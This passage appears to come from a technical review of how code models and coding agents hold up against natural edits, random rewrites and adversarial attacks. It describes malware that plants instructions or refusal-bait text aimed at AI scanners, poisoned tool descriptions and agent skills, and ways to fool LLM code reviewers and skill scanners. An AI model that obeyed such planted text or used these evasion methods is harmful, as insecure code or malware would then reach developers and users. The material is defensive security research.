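| Mahmud and colleagues, average of 16 configurations | Random rewrites | 81.5% | 79.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Synthetic changes | 63.3% | 49.7% |
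| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mined edits | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Chang and colleagues, average of six agents | Random names | 100%, by selection | 88.2% |
| Chang and colleagues, average of six agents | Chosen names | 100%, by selection | 68.9% |

The type of task may account for much of the difference between the 26.5-point drop from natural edits and the 2.2-point drop from random rewrites, so these figures don't show that natural edits do twelve times as much harm. The agents fixing issues had a description of the problem and could check their work with tests, while the agents looking for security holes had no description to guide them. Inserting dead code alone lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success by 10 points in the security task, but mixtures of random changes, often including dead code, lowered success by only about 2 points in issue resolution.

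In the security task, the kinds of edits developers make can do about as much damage as the worst synthetic change, and they are harder for the agent to undo. This supports fixing natural failures first in tools that look for vulnerabilities, where a large share of failures happen without an attacker. In issue resolution, random rewrites hurt agents so little that making agents robust to them may bring less benefit. The naming experiment supports working on attacks sooner for agents that read strangers' code, because names chosen by a person led the agent to write insecure code far more often than random names did.

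None of the three teams tested natural, random and adversarial rewrites on the same tasks with the same agent, but such a test is feasible. If an agent succeeds about 80% of the time and runs are treated as independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two kinds of rewrite requires roughly 1,000 runs of each. Mahmud and colleagues used 2,160 runs for each combination of model and scaffold. The adversarial search would take the most compute because it has to run each promising rewrite several times.

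## Who could attack a developer tool, and what has been seen so far

In Chang and colleagues' naming experiment, the attacker could edit the file that the agent was about to complete, and could test names on the same agent beforehand. Few real attackers can do both. How much adversarial rewrites matter therefore depends on the tool, especially on who writes the code it reads.

### Five uses and their attackers

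A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. For five common uses of code models, it looks roughly like this:

| Use | Who supplies the code | What an attacker gains | What an attacker can see of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing one's own code | The developer, and colleagues whose files the tool also reads | Insecure code under somebody else's name | Its suggestions, by using the same product |
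| Searching shared code | Anybody whose code the service indexes | Users copy the attacker's snippet | The search rankings |
| An agent working with outside dependencies | Authors of packages, tools and add-ons | Insecure code, or the agent's access to files and passwords | Whatever any user of the same agent sees |
| Reviewing strangers' contributions | The contributor | The project accepts a hidden flaw | The review, often with reasons |
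| Scanning packages for malware | The package's author | Malware reaches users | Sometimes only whether the package stays online |

A developer who works alone on their own code has no attacker to worry about. In a shared project, a malicious colleague could attack through the assistant, but they could also write the flaw themselves. The main advantage of using the assistant is deniability, because the insecure code then appears in somebody else's commit.

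It is easy to publish code that a search service will index, but a user still has to choose the attacker's snippet and copy it. An agent can use outside code without the user doing either, which makes outside dependencies more dangerous. Installing a package often runs some of its code, so a malicious author may not need to fool the agent. Fooling the agent matters more when it only reads the package or decides whether to install it.

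Code review and malware scanning are different because the attacker has to get past the model to succeed. A contributor can read the review, revise the code and try again, although the maintainers may notice repeated attempts. If the project uses a product that anybody can buy, the attacker can test code against it in private.

Attackers rarely see a model's internals or confidence scores in any of these settings, so most published attacks, including DAMP and ALERT, wouldn't work directly. An outsider has to either develop an attack on a small public model and hope it also works on the target, or keep trying changes until one works.

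### Rewrites, false claims and instructions

In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions for the model, whereas an adversarial rewrite contains no instructions. For the earlier C function that copies a name into a buffer without checking its length, renaming `buf` to `data` to fool a detector is an adversarial rewrite, while adding a comment with an instruction to report the function as safe is prompt injection.

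A false comment that the caller has already checked the length falls between the two. It contains no instructions and doesn't change the code. Much like a misleading name, it gives the model false evidence about the program.

None of these changes affects what the program does, so a test suite can't distinguish them, but they exploit different weaknesses. A model that never followed instructions inside a file would be immune to injected ones, but a false comment or the names in a function could still mislead it.

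### Assistants that read a colleague's code

*XOXO* describes an attack by a malicious colleague who has permission to change a shared project. The attacker renames something in a file that a coding assistant will later read as context. The paper also surveyed seven major assistants and found that all of them collected context automatically and none let users view, limit or log it.

In their demonstration, the attacker dropped one word from the name of a shared variable. GitHub Copilot then wrote a database query with an SQL injection vulnerability, which lets a user's input run as a database command. With the original name, it had written a safe version. The vendor fixed this case after the researchers reported it.

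They also simulated an assistant with eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received three solved problems as context and then tried to solve a new one. On average, changing names in the context made the models write faulty code for 83.67% of the problems they otherwise solved. In a separate test, the name changes made them write working but insecure code 52.26% of the time.

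The first figure has little bearing on security, since an arbitrary bug rarely helps an attacker. The second is more relevant, but the models' starting scores of 36% to 52% fit a benchmark of 25 tasks, so it probably comes from only 9 to 13 programs per model. The prompt also told the models to follow the naming conventions in the context, which may have made names affect their output more than usual.

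The attack on security took an average of about 2,900 to 5,900 queries, depending on the model. This may explain why it succeeded only 2.1% of the time when Chang and colleagues limited it to 200 queries. Most of its success came from the number of attempts. In the test for faulty code, using the model's confidence to guide the search raised the success rate by at most 8.79 percentage points over an unguided search.

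A real attacker would also have to predict what a colleague will ask the assistant to write and which files it will read. Issue trackers and feature requests give some clues. But the researchers acknowledge that a rewrite may work in one context and fail in another.

Attackers can try to influence an assistant through comments and documentation as well as variable names. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) reports 2,800 experiments on attacks that use all three to push models towards exploitable code.

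### Getting a snippet to the top of a search

The attack on code search needs less access to the victim. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can get code into the index, for example through a fraudulent repository or a malicious commit. The attacker has to guess the user's question, although one part of the study optimises a snippet for several questions at once.

The danger could grow as coding models retrieve examples before writing code. A person searching for a fast way to load data would probably notice if a snippet wrote a file instead. An agent that collects several snippets automatically might not check each one, and an attacker could make a snippet do roughly what was requested, but insecurely.

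Still, an attacker might not need an optimised rewrite. Wang and colleagues observe that search models tend to rank code higher when it shares words with the question. A malicious author could therefore choose words by hand that are likely to appear in questions, as website owners have long done to rise in search results.

### Do adversarial comments fool code reviewers?

The most reassuring evidence on comments comes from *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and gave them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some versions had comments falsely claiming that a security team had approved the code. These comments changed the models' detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

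The study's 14,012 evaluations make it sound more conclusive than it is. They are repeated runs on the same 100 programs, and 4,646 of them tested defences. Thornton's significance test compares how many flaws a model found only without the comment with how many it found only with it. If a comment hides five flaws and reveals none, the result is

$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

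which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A net loss of five flaws in 100 could therefore never count as significant for a single model. The most elaborate comments appeared on only 30 programs, where five flaws would be a drop of 17 points.

Thornton also contrasts these results with success rates of 75% to 100% for comments that attack code generation, but the 100% comes from a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. And the comments weren't purely false claims, since one example also includes an instruction to the reviewer not to report the flaw.

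The main finding holds despite these problems. Some models did slightly better with the comments and others slightly worse, so fixed comments of this kind probably have little average effect on such models. The five commercial models missed 4% to 11% of the flaws even without any comments, so ordinary misses were at least as large a problem as the attack on this benchmark.

Thornton left a harder test, an attacker who learns from each failure, to future work. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had a language model write false safety claims in code comments, read the detector's explanation of its verdict and revise the claims. The model tried ten styles of comment with up to five rounds of revision, so each attack needed at most 61 queries. Against four detectors, it hid more than 90% of 125 flaws that could make a C or C++ program use a null pointer and crash.

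Wu and Nita-Rotaru call some of the detectors frontier systems, but the strongest model inside them was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Two others had only 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gap between their results and Thornton's could come from the adaptive attacker, the weaker models or both. Neither study shows whether the best current models would resist an attacker who keeps revising.

### Ordinary text around the code

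A review tool often receives the author's name, a description of the change and earlier scan results along with the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite Thornton's study as evidence that the best models have become resilient to adversarial comments. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, they instead tested this surrounding text. They kept each function the same and told the model, for example, that a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer had written it.

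All eight models changed some verdicts. Alarming text made them report more real flaws but also more flaws in safe code, so they got no better at telling flawed code from safe code. These differences can arise without an attacker, since an honest junior developer and an honest senior one might get different verdicts on the same code.

To turn this into an attack, Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review system in which the attacker could forge details of the commit and supply an invented scan report. The table shows the share of previously detected flaws that five of the models then called safe:

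| Model | Author's reputation | Wording of the task | Earlier scan result | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.5% | 76.9% | 67.4% | 97.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 31.7% | 10.3% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.0% | 25.1% | 5.9% | 45.5% |

The 97% figure applies to one open model. An attacker who knew the best option for each commercial model would have hidden 33% to 45% of the flaws, which is still a lot for a security check. If the models' verdicts vary between runs, some of these flaws might have been missed on a second run even without the attack. The test also used single functions, and many projects would make it hard to forge an author's identity.

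File size may affect detection more than the content of misleading comments does. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes an experiment with 18,400 requests, in which the company scattered such comments through scripts. According to SecurityBrief, the models detected close to 100% of the malicious scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. Legitimate projects also contain very large files, so this weakness affects ordinary use as well as attacks.

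### Optimised strings against vulnerability detectors

These studies of comments and surrounding text all use readable language. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) instead used the gradients of an open 14-billion-parameter model to compute strings that make a detector more likely to answer "benign". They put the strings in parts of a program that don't affect its behaviour, such as names, comments and dead code.

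The strings also worked on closed models without further search. GPT-4o missed 87% of the flaws it had previously found, and GPT-5-mini 44%, under at least one of five kinds of insertion. As in the naming experiment, deliberately chosen text did far more harm than random text. In one comparison using comments, optimised strings succeeded 91.5% of the time and random ones 13.2%.

GPT-4o found only 46% of the flaws in the original code, so it was a weak detector even before the attack. GPT-5-mini found 74% and was much harder to fool. This gives some reason to expect newer models to resist better, though two models can't establish a trend. The strings look like gibberish, and Sun and colleagues exclude human reviewers from their threat model, so the attack is suited to automatic checks that nobody supervises.

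### What attackers have planted so far

At least one vendor advises using its code reviewer only on trusted contributions. Anthropic's code-review action has Claude check proposed changes for security problems, and Anthropic warns on the action's official GitHub page that it is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks." A project that follows this advice won't use the reviewer on strangers' code, where it would face the most attackers.

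Malware authors have already tried to influence AI scanners through prompt injection. Koi Security found a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, containing unused text with an instruction to forget prior knowledge and a claim that the code was legitimate. The package, uploaded in February 2024, had 18,988 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). The downloads don't show that the text fooled a scanner, because many packages are never scanned by AI.

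In June 2026, a campaign called Hades infected bioinformatics packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The attackers included text about biological and nuclear weapons so that an AI scanner's safety rules would stop it before it reached the malicious code (Ferreira, 2026, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*). ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) summarises two security companies' findings from the same broader campaign. Socket found fake system instructions along with the text meant to trigger a refusal, and StepSecurity found a prompt telling the model to report the package as clean.

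SecurityWeek counts 471 malicious artifacts across the affected npm and PyPI packages, which measures the size of the campaign but not how often the text worked. According to Socket's researchers, quoted in SC Media, the trick is practical against "naïve LLM-first triage systems", but conventional detection methods still work.

ESET found a similar decoy in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET classes this as a very simple attempt at prompt injection. The comment is addressed to the model and meant to control its response, though it doesn't include instructions on what to conclude about the script. A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanner is badly designed and then lets the file through. Zscaler advises companies to escalate such files instead of clearing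 them.

ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up a model's context window. This resembles the file-size problem that Cloudflare measured, and is neither prompt injection nor a rewrite chosen for its meaning.

### Attacks on the agents themselves

Some attackers want an agent to act for them. SC Media describes malware that installs tools for a developer's coding assistant. The tools' descriptions contain instructions to collect passwords and access keys, which the malware then steals. This is prompt injection through an outside dependency, and it can gain the attacker much more than a single insecure function in the developer's code would.

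Agent skills carry a similar risk. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. After analysing 35,878 skills, the company published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026).

Hidden instructions are a separate kind of attack from adversarial rewrites. They also differ from typical prompt injection, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. A rule against obeying any outside text would make every skill useless, so somebody has to judge whether each instruction is acceptable.

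The scanners that make this judgement can be bypassed. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways to get past Cisco's skill scanner and describes changes Trail of Bits submitted to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, describes a harmless test skill that the security firm AIR got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Both were tests by security companies, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often attackers do it.

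### Why attackers seem to prefer cheap tricks

None of these incidents clearly involves an optimised rewrite, so sceptics can reasonably conclude that attackers have little use for one. The best support for this view is *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which covers 84 malware samples that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All of them contained ordinary language meant to influence an AI scanner.

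Such text takes almost no effort to add. In one early sample, a two-line comment described the script as harmless, and over the next 15 months at least four other attackers copied that comment word for word into nine scripts. The best techniques worked in about 35% of Talos's test runs. An attacker who can get that result by pasting a sentence has little reason to run thousands of queries to choose names.

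But Talos found these samples by looking for language addressed to AI tools. A program with carefully chosen names and no such language would not have been in the collection, whether or not attackers were writing them. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two possibilities predict the same observation:

$$\frac{P(\text{no rewrites in the collection}\mid\text{attackers use them})}{P(\text{no rewrites in the collection}\mid\text{attackers don't})}\approx 1$$

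The collection is good evidence that attackers use text that takes little effort to write, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they also use rewrites. Analysts who read malware by hand might not recognise a rewrite either, because malware authors have long renamed variables and scrambled code to frustrate people and conventional scanners. A strange name therefore doesn't show whether its author was targeting them or an AI tool.

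Subtle rewrites would be harder to notice than a request for nuclear weapons advice. The renamed variable in the Copilot demonstration would look harmless in almost any code review. But some effective rewrites, such as the gibberish strings, are not subtle. Wang and colleagues found that their unrestricted search often produced long, unintelligible names, which people and coding agents could easily spot. When they required the new names to follow the original style, the code looked more plausible and the attack was only slightly weaker.

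Attackers may also change their methods as scanners improve. Fetterman recommends that scanners treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This would defeat the simplest tricks, but misleading names and false comments would still get through because they already work as evidence. For tools that review strangers' code or scan packages, the incidents so far justify dealing with planted instructions first, but not assuming that rewrites will appear only in research.

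Package registries could look for rewrites directly by taking malicious packages that an AI scanner had passed, replacing the names with neutral ones and scanning them again. If the scanner then caught many of them, and the same change rarely made it flag harmless packages, the original names had probably helped the malware get through. This wouldn't prove that anyone chose the names to evade the scanner, but a series of uploads from one account that differed only in these names would be strong evidence that someone was searching for ones that worked.

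## Whether defences against one kind of change help with the other

If one defence made models reliable on both natural variation and adversarial rewrites, the order in which developers tackled the two problems would matter much less. In the experiments so far, defences against one kind of change have helped most with the other when both involve names. There is little evidence that training a model to cope with renaming also prepares it for restructured code.

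### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the rewrite of each program that currently gives the highest loss, then adjusts the model's internal numbers $w$ to reduce the loss on that rewrite:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} L(w,q(x),y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a program, $y$ is its correct label and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of allowed rewrites. The inner maximization is an attack, such as the $k$-adversary, and the outer minimization is the training.

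Take an invented vulnerability detector with only two weights. The weight $w_1$ applies to an unchecked copy into a buffer, and $w_2$ applies to the buffer's name, which counts as $n=1$ for `buf`, $0$ for `tmp` and $-1$ for `data`. For a function with an unchecked copy, the detector's confidence in the label "vulnerable" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1+w_2 n)}}$$

With $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=1$, the confidence is 0.82 for `buf`, 0.62 for `tmp` and 0.38 for `data`. The function is vulnerable under all three names, so the loss is highest where the confidence is lowest, and the attack uses `data`. With a step size of 1, the training step adds $1-p$ to $w_1$ and $(1-p)n$ to $w_2$. This raises $w_1$ to 1.12 and lowers $w_2$ to 0.38, so the detector relies more on the copy and less on the name.

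Data augmentation is simpler. The developer adds a fixed set of rewrites to the training data before training starts, without checking which ones the model finds hard. The table compares one training step on each version of the function:

| Version used for the step | Confidence with `buf` | With `tmp` | With `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step yet | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| `buf` (ordinary training) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
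| `tmp` (augmentation with a random name) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| `data` (adversarial training) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Only the step on `data` corrects the mistake. Augmentation could also have picked `data` by chance, but with thousands of possible names it would usually miss the worst one. The drawback of adversarial training is that it has to repeat the search throughout training, because the worst rewrite changes as the model does.

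### Random names gave much of the protection

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared these methods on two function-naming models and four datasets. To save time, they prepared the structural changes in advance and allowed the attack only one change per program. Adversarial training beat augmentation under attack in all eight comparisons. They also tried a middle version, which still picked the most damaging kind of change but filled in the names and text at random. These are the F1 scores on one Java dataset:

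| Training | Sequence-to-sequence, original code | Under attack | code2seq, original code | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| Augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 19.7 |
| Random names and text | 38.1 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| Chosen names and text | 37.8 | 32.8 | 40.6 | 27.5 |

Across the eight comparisons, training with random names achieved between 48% and 84% of the improvement from full adversarial training. The two methods did about equally well against random rewrites, so training on attacks protected the models against those too. But models trained with random names remained more vulnerable to gradient attacks than those given full adversarial training.

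Adversarial training also raised the score on original code in seven of the eight comparisons. The version with random names often did just as well on original code, so the improvement probably came from training on more varied code. Training against one change at a time also helped against five changes in a row. On the Java dataset above, the sequence-to-sequence model scored 29.7 under the five-step attack after this training and 9.8 after ordinary training.

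### Letting the model decline to answer

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, had less success with adversarial training alone. Their models predicted the types, such as number or string, of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. Across five kinds of model, adversarial training raised robustness by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

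They therefore let the model abstain when it was unsure, and trimmed each program to the parts that mattered for the prediction. For example, to predict what `parseInt(hex, radix)` returns, a model needs the name `parseInt` and perhaps the number of arguments, but not the arguments' names. After trimming, renaming `hex` can't affect the answer. They trained several models in sequence, with each later model handling some of the cases on which the earlier ones had abstained.

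When required to be almost perfectly accurate, the paper's best model answered about 30% of the cases and was robust on 99.98%. But this measure counts abstaining as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100% for robustness. The best model answered correctly under every rewrite tested for only about 26% of all cases. When the final model had to answer every case, robustness for one kind of model was 67.0%, up from 52.1% after ordinary training, and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.7%.

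A few errors remained even at the strictest setting, after Bielik and Vechev had dealt with nearly all the attacks. They trace these errors to code structures that appeared in neither the training data nor their rewrites, so the remaining errors came from natural variation.

Abstaining is useful in a code review tool that can pass difficult cases to a person, but an attacker could exploit this by submitting many confusing changes to use up the reviewers' time.

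### Nudging names inside the model

Searching for real names makes adversarial training slow. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid this search with SPACE, a method that changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside a model. Because these numbers can change by tiny amounts, SPACE can use the gradient to shift them in the direction that most hurts the model's performance. It changes only the embeddings of names, not those of keywords such as `while`, and makes the same change to every occurrence of a name. The changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real name.

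On the Devign vulnerability data, SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's ordinary accuracy from 64.1% to 66.1% and lowered the attack success rates:

| Training | MHM's success rate | ALERT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Augmentation with real rewrites | 56.2% | 75.9% |
| Random nudges to names | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| SPACE | 44.3% | 65.9% |

Random nudges again provided a large part of the benefit, although ALERT still succeeded about two thirds of the time against the best model.

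SPACE also helped with rewrites that were not designed to fool the model. Li and colleagues applied a fixed set of transformations to a code search benchmark in six languages. These lowered GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank by 6.6 points when the model had ordinary training, but by only 2.1 points when it was trained with SPACE. This is good evidence that a defence against attacks can help with random rewrites, at least when they resemble the changes used in training.

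### Training on one attack, testing on another

Duan and colleagues tested whether protection against one attack carries over to others. They split each test set in two, attacked the first half, and retrained the models on the original training data plus the resulting rewrites. They tested the retrained models on successful rewrites of the second half. This is closer to augmentation than to full adversarial training, because the rewrites stayed fixed while the model changed.

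In vulnerability detection, accuracy on Strike's rewrites, averaged over three models, depended heavily on which attack had supplied the training examples:

| Attack used for retraining | What it changes | Accuracy on Strike's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Structure and names | 68.6% |
| CODA | Structure and names | 55.4% |
| ALERT | Names only | 50.8% |

The test sets contained only successful attacks, so the models must have scored zero on them before retraining. Their score of 50.8% after retraining is close to what guessing would achieve, about 50%, because the task has only two possible answers. Training on ALERT's renamings may therefore have taught the models nothing useful about Strike's mixture of changes. Retraining alone could also have changed some answers, and the comparison doesn't include models retrained without attack rewrites.

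Retraining seemed to transfer better in clone detection. Models retrained on BeamAttack's rewrites scored 75.1% on Strike's rewrites, and models retrained on rewrites from ITGen, another renaming attack, scored 77.7%. But retraining on the attack used in the test didn't always work best. When summarisation models were tested on ALERT's rewrites, those retrained on Strike scored 13.6 out of 100 for overlap with the reference summary, and those retrained on ALERT itself scored 12.9.

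Duan and colleagues report no noticeable drop in performance on ordinary code after retraining on Strike. But the rewrites in the test sets were fixed, so the scores don't show how well the retrained models would handle rewrites from a new search aimed at them. The experiment also didn't include changes made by real developers.

### Random rewrites and attacks side by side

Dong and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on the same models. Their method, GenCode, generates new versions of the training programs in each round and keeps those with the highest loss. It uses 18 refactorings, such as renaming variables and adding dead code, and five text edits that can break the program, such as deleting random words. GenCode is a loose form of adversarial training because it picks the hardest examples from a limited selection.

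They call their other test "natural robustness", but it applies one randomly chosen refactoring to each program, so it measures robustness to random rewrites. These are some of the results for CodeBERT on detecting bugs in Python:

| Training method | Accuracy on random rewrites | ALERT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 42.3% |
| Translate the code into another language and back | 82.4% | 69.9% |
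| Replace words with synonyms | 89.9% | 53.9% |
| Delete random words | 93.8% | 41.3% |
| MixCode (blends pairs of programs) | 95.4% | 41.0% |
| GenCode | 95.6% | 31.3% |

Robustness to random rewrites mostly rose and fell with robustness to attack, but MixCode and GenCode were almost equal on random rewrites and 10 points apart under attack. A developer who tested only on random rewrites would have missed that difference.

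The relationship was weaker in authorship attribution. Replacing words with synonyms lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on random rewrites from 87.6% to 62.8%, but the ALERT attack's success rate also fell slightly, from 56.1% to 52.7%. An attack success rate counts only programs the model originally got right, so it can fall even when the model becomes much less useful.

GenCode also had an advantage on the random rewrites because it trains models on the same 18 refactorings that the test used. It raised accuracy on random rewrites by less than one point on average for two larger 7-billion-parameter models, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Dong and colleagues didn't attack these two models. GenCode took the most computing time of the training methods they compared.

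### When better repair is not better robustness

Le-Cong and colleagues get closer to natural variation by selecting renamings with their automatic measure of naturalness. As mentioned earlier, RepairLLaMA scored higher after training on the most natural 20% of renamings and lower after training on all of them. The full results also show how its exact-match scores on original and rewritten bugs moved together:

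| Share of renamings added | Original bugs | Rewritten bugs | Rewritten score as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 27.5% | 37.7% |
| 20% | 80.3% | 30.3% | 37.7% |
| 40% | 72.4% | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| 60% | 67.4% | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| 80% | 69.1% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| 100% | 61.0% | 23.0% | 37.7% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, hardly changes. The natural renamings made the model better at repair in general, but it still lost about 62% of its score on rewritten bugs, so by this measure it became no more robust. A ratio this constant is surprising and could also come from how the scores were calculated. The experiment didn't include an attack, so it doesn't show whether natural renamings protect against adversarial ones.

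### A guarantee from a majority vote

All the defences described so far might fail against a better search for adversarial rewrites. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) instead aim for a guarantee by using randomised smoothing in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*. Their method, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program and scrambles a random 90% of the names in each, keeping the program valid. The model labels every copy, and ENBECOME returns the most common label. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

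The guarantee turns average robustness into worst-case robustness for a limited number of name changes. Suppose a program has $h$ names and each copy leaves $k$ of them untouched. If an attacker changes $r$ names, the chance that at least one of these survives in a given copy is

$$\beta = 1-\binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

The attack has no effect on the other copies, because the scrambling has hidden every name the attacker changed. If the model labels a share $p$ of the possible copies correctly, the attack can lower that share by at most $\beta$. The vote therefore stays correct if $p-\beta>\tfrac{1}{2}$.

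Suppose there are ten names, each copy leaves one untouched, and $p=0.95$. If an attacker changes three names, $\beta=0.3$ and at least 65% of the possible copies still get the right label. If the attacker changes five, only 45% are certain to get it, and the guarantee no longer holds. In practice $p$ is estimated from the 100 copies, so a small chance of error remains.

Han and colleagues report that their guarantee covers, on average, 1.63 of the 6.55 names in a program for vulnerability detection, and 2.39 of 8.20 for clone detection. An attacker who can rename everything can exceed these limits, and so can a colleague with a different naming style. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to a program's structure.

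The proof also wrongly assumes that scrambling hides a name completely. The method only edits the name's characters, and in one example `env` becomes `enQv`, which still reveals much of the original. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as though they were independent. The reported limits are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, the vote lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 42.4% to 9.7%, while SPACE lowered it to 27.3%. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.2%, although the abstract reports a drop. On another dataset, CodeChef, accuracy fell by 4.26 points. Each prediction took 0.72 seconds with the vote, compared with 0.010 to 0.015 seconds for the retrained models.

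### Normalising the code first

A tool can also remove differences before the model reads the code. To normalise names, it could call the first variable `v0`, the next `v1`, and so on. The C function from the renaming attack by hand would then look like this, whether its variables had been called `buf` and `len` or `data` and `size`:

```c
void save_name(char *v0) {
    char v1[16];
    int v2 = strlen(v0);
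    memcpy(v1, v0, v2);
    log_name(v1, v2);
}
```

The model receives the same text whatever the variables are named, so their names cannot change its answer. This protects against careless naming as well as adversarial renaming, and requires no search.

Normalising also removes accurate names. When Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec without variable names, its score fell by about 10%. Normalised code may also be unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary code. When Li and colleagues tested code search on Python functions with parameters renamed to `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on, SPACE raised the scores of two models by 5.4 and 6.1 points. Normalising might therefore work better with a model trained to rely less on names.

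Restructuring is much harder to undo. A tool can apply particular rules, such as turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop or deleting code under `if (false)`. But no algorithm can rewrite all programs so that two have the same text exactly when they behave the same way. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether any two programs are equivalent by comparing their rewritten texts, which Rice's theorem rules out.

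Even where a rule exists, it may not help. A tool could copy every helper function back into the places that call it, but this would make many projects far longer. Zhu and colleagues' agent also did worse when they made that kind of change.

### Defences for coding agents

Most of these results come from small models trained for one task, such as naming a function or labelling it as vulnerable. Han and colleagues included two larger code models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, but these were right only about half the time on a yes-or-no task even before the attack. None of these training or voting experiments covers a frontier coding agent.

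The methods would also be expensive to apply to agents. The budget in Zhu and colleagues' main test was $2 a run. At that rate, trying eight rewrites of each of 1,000 training tasks would cost $16,000 for one pass, compared with $2,000 without the search. A vote over 100 copies would cost $200 per task. Agents also write different fixes for the same bug, so a tool would need a way to decide which fixes count as the same vote.

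Developers can clean up code before analysis with fewer resources than retraining the model would take. In Zhu and colleagues' test, however, clean-up undid far more of the damage from synthetic changes than from edits modelled on real commits. Developers who use clean-up to handle misleading names would still need another remedy for restructured code.
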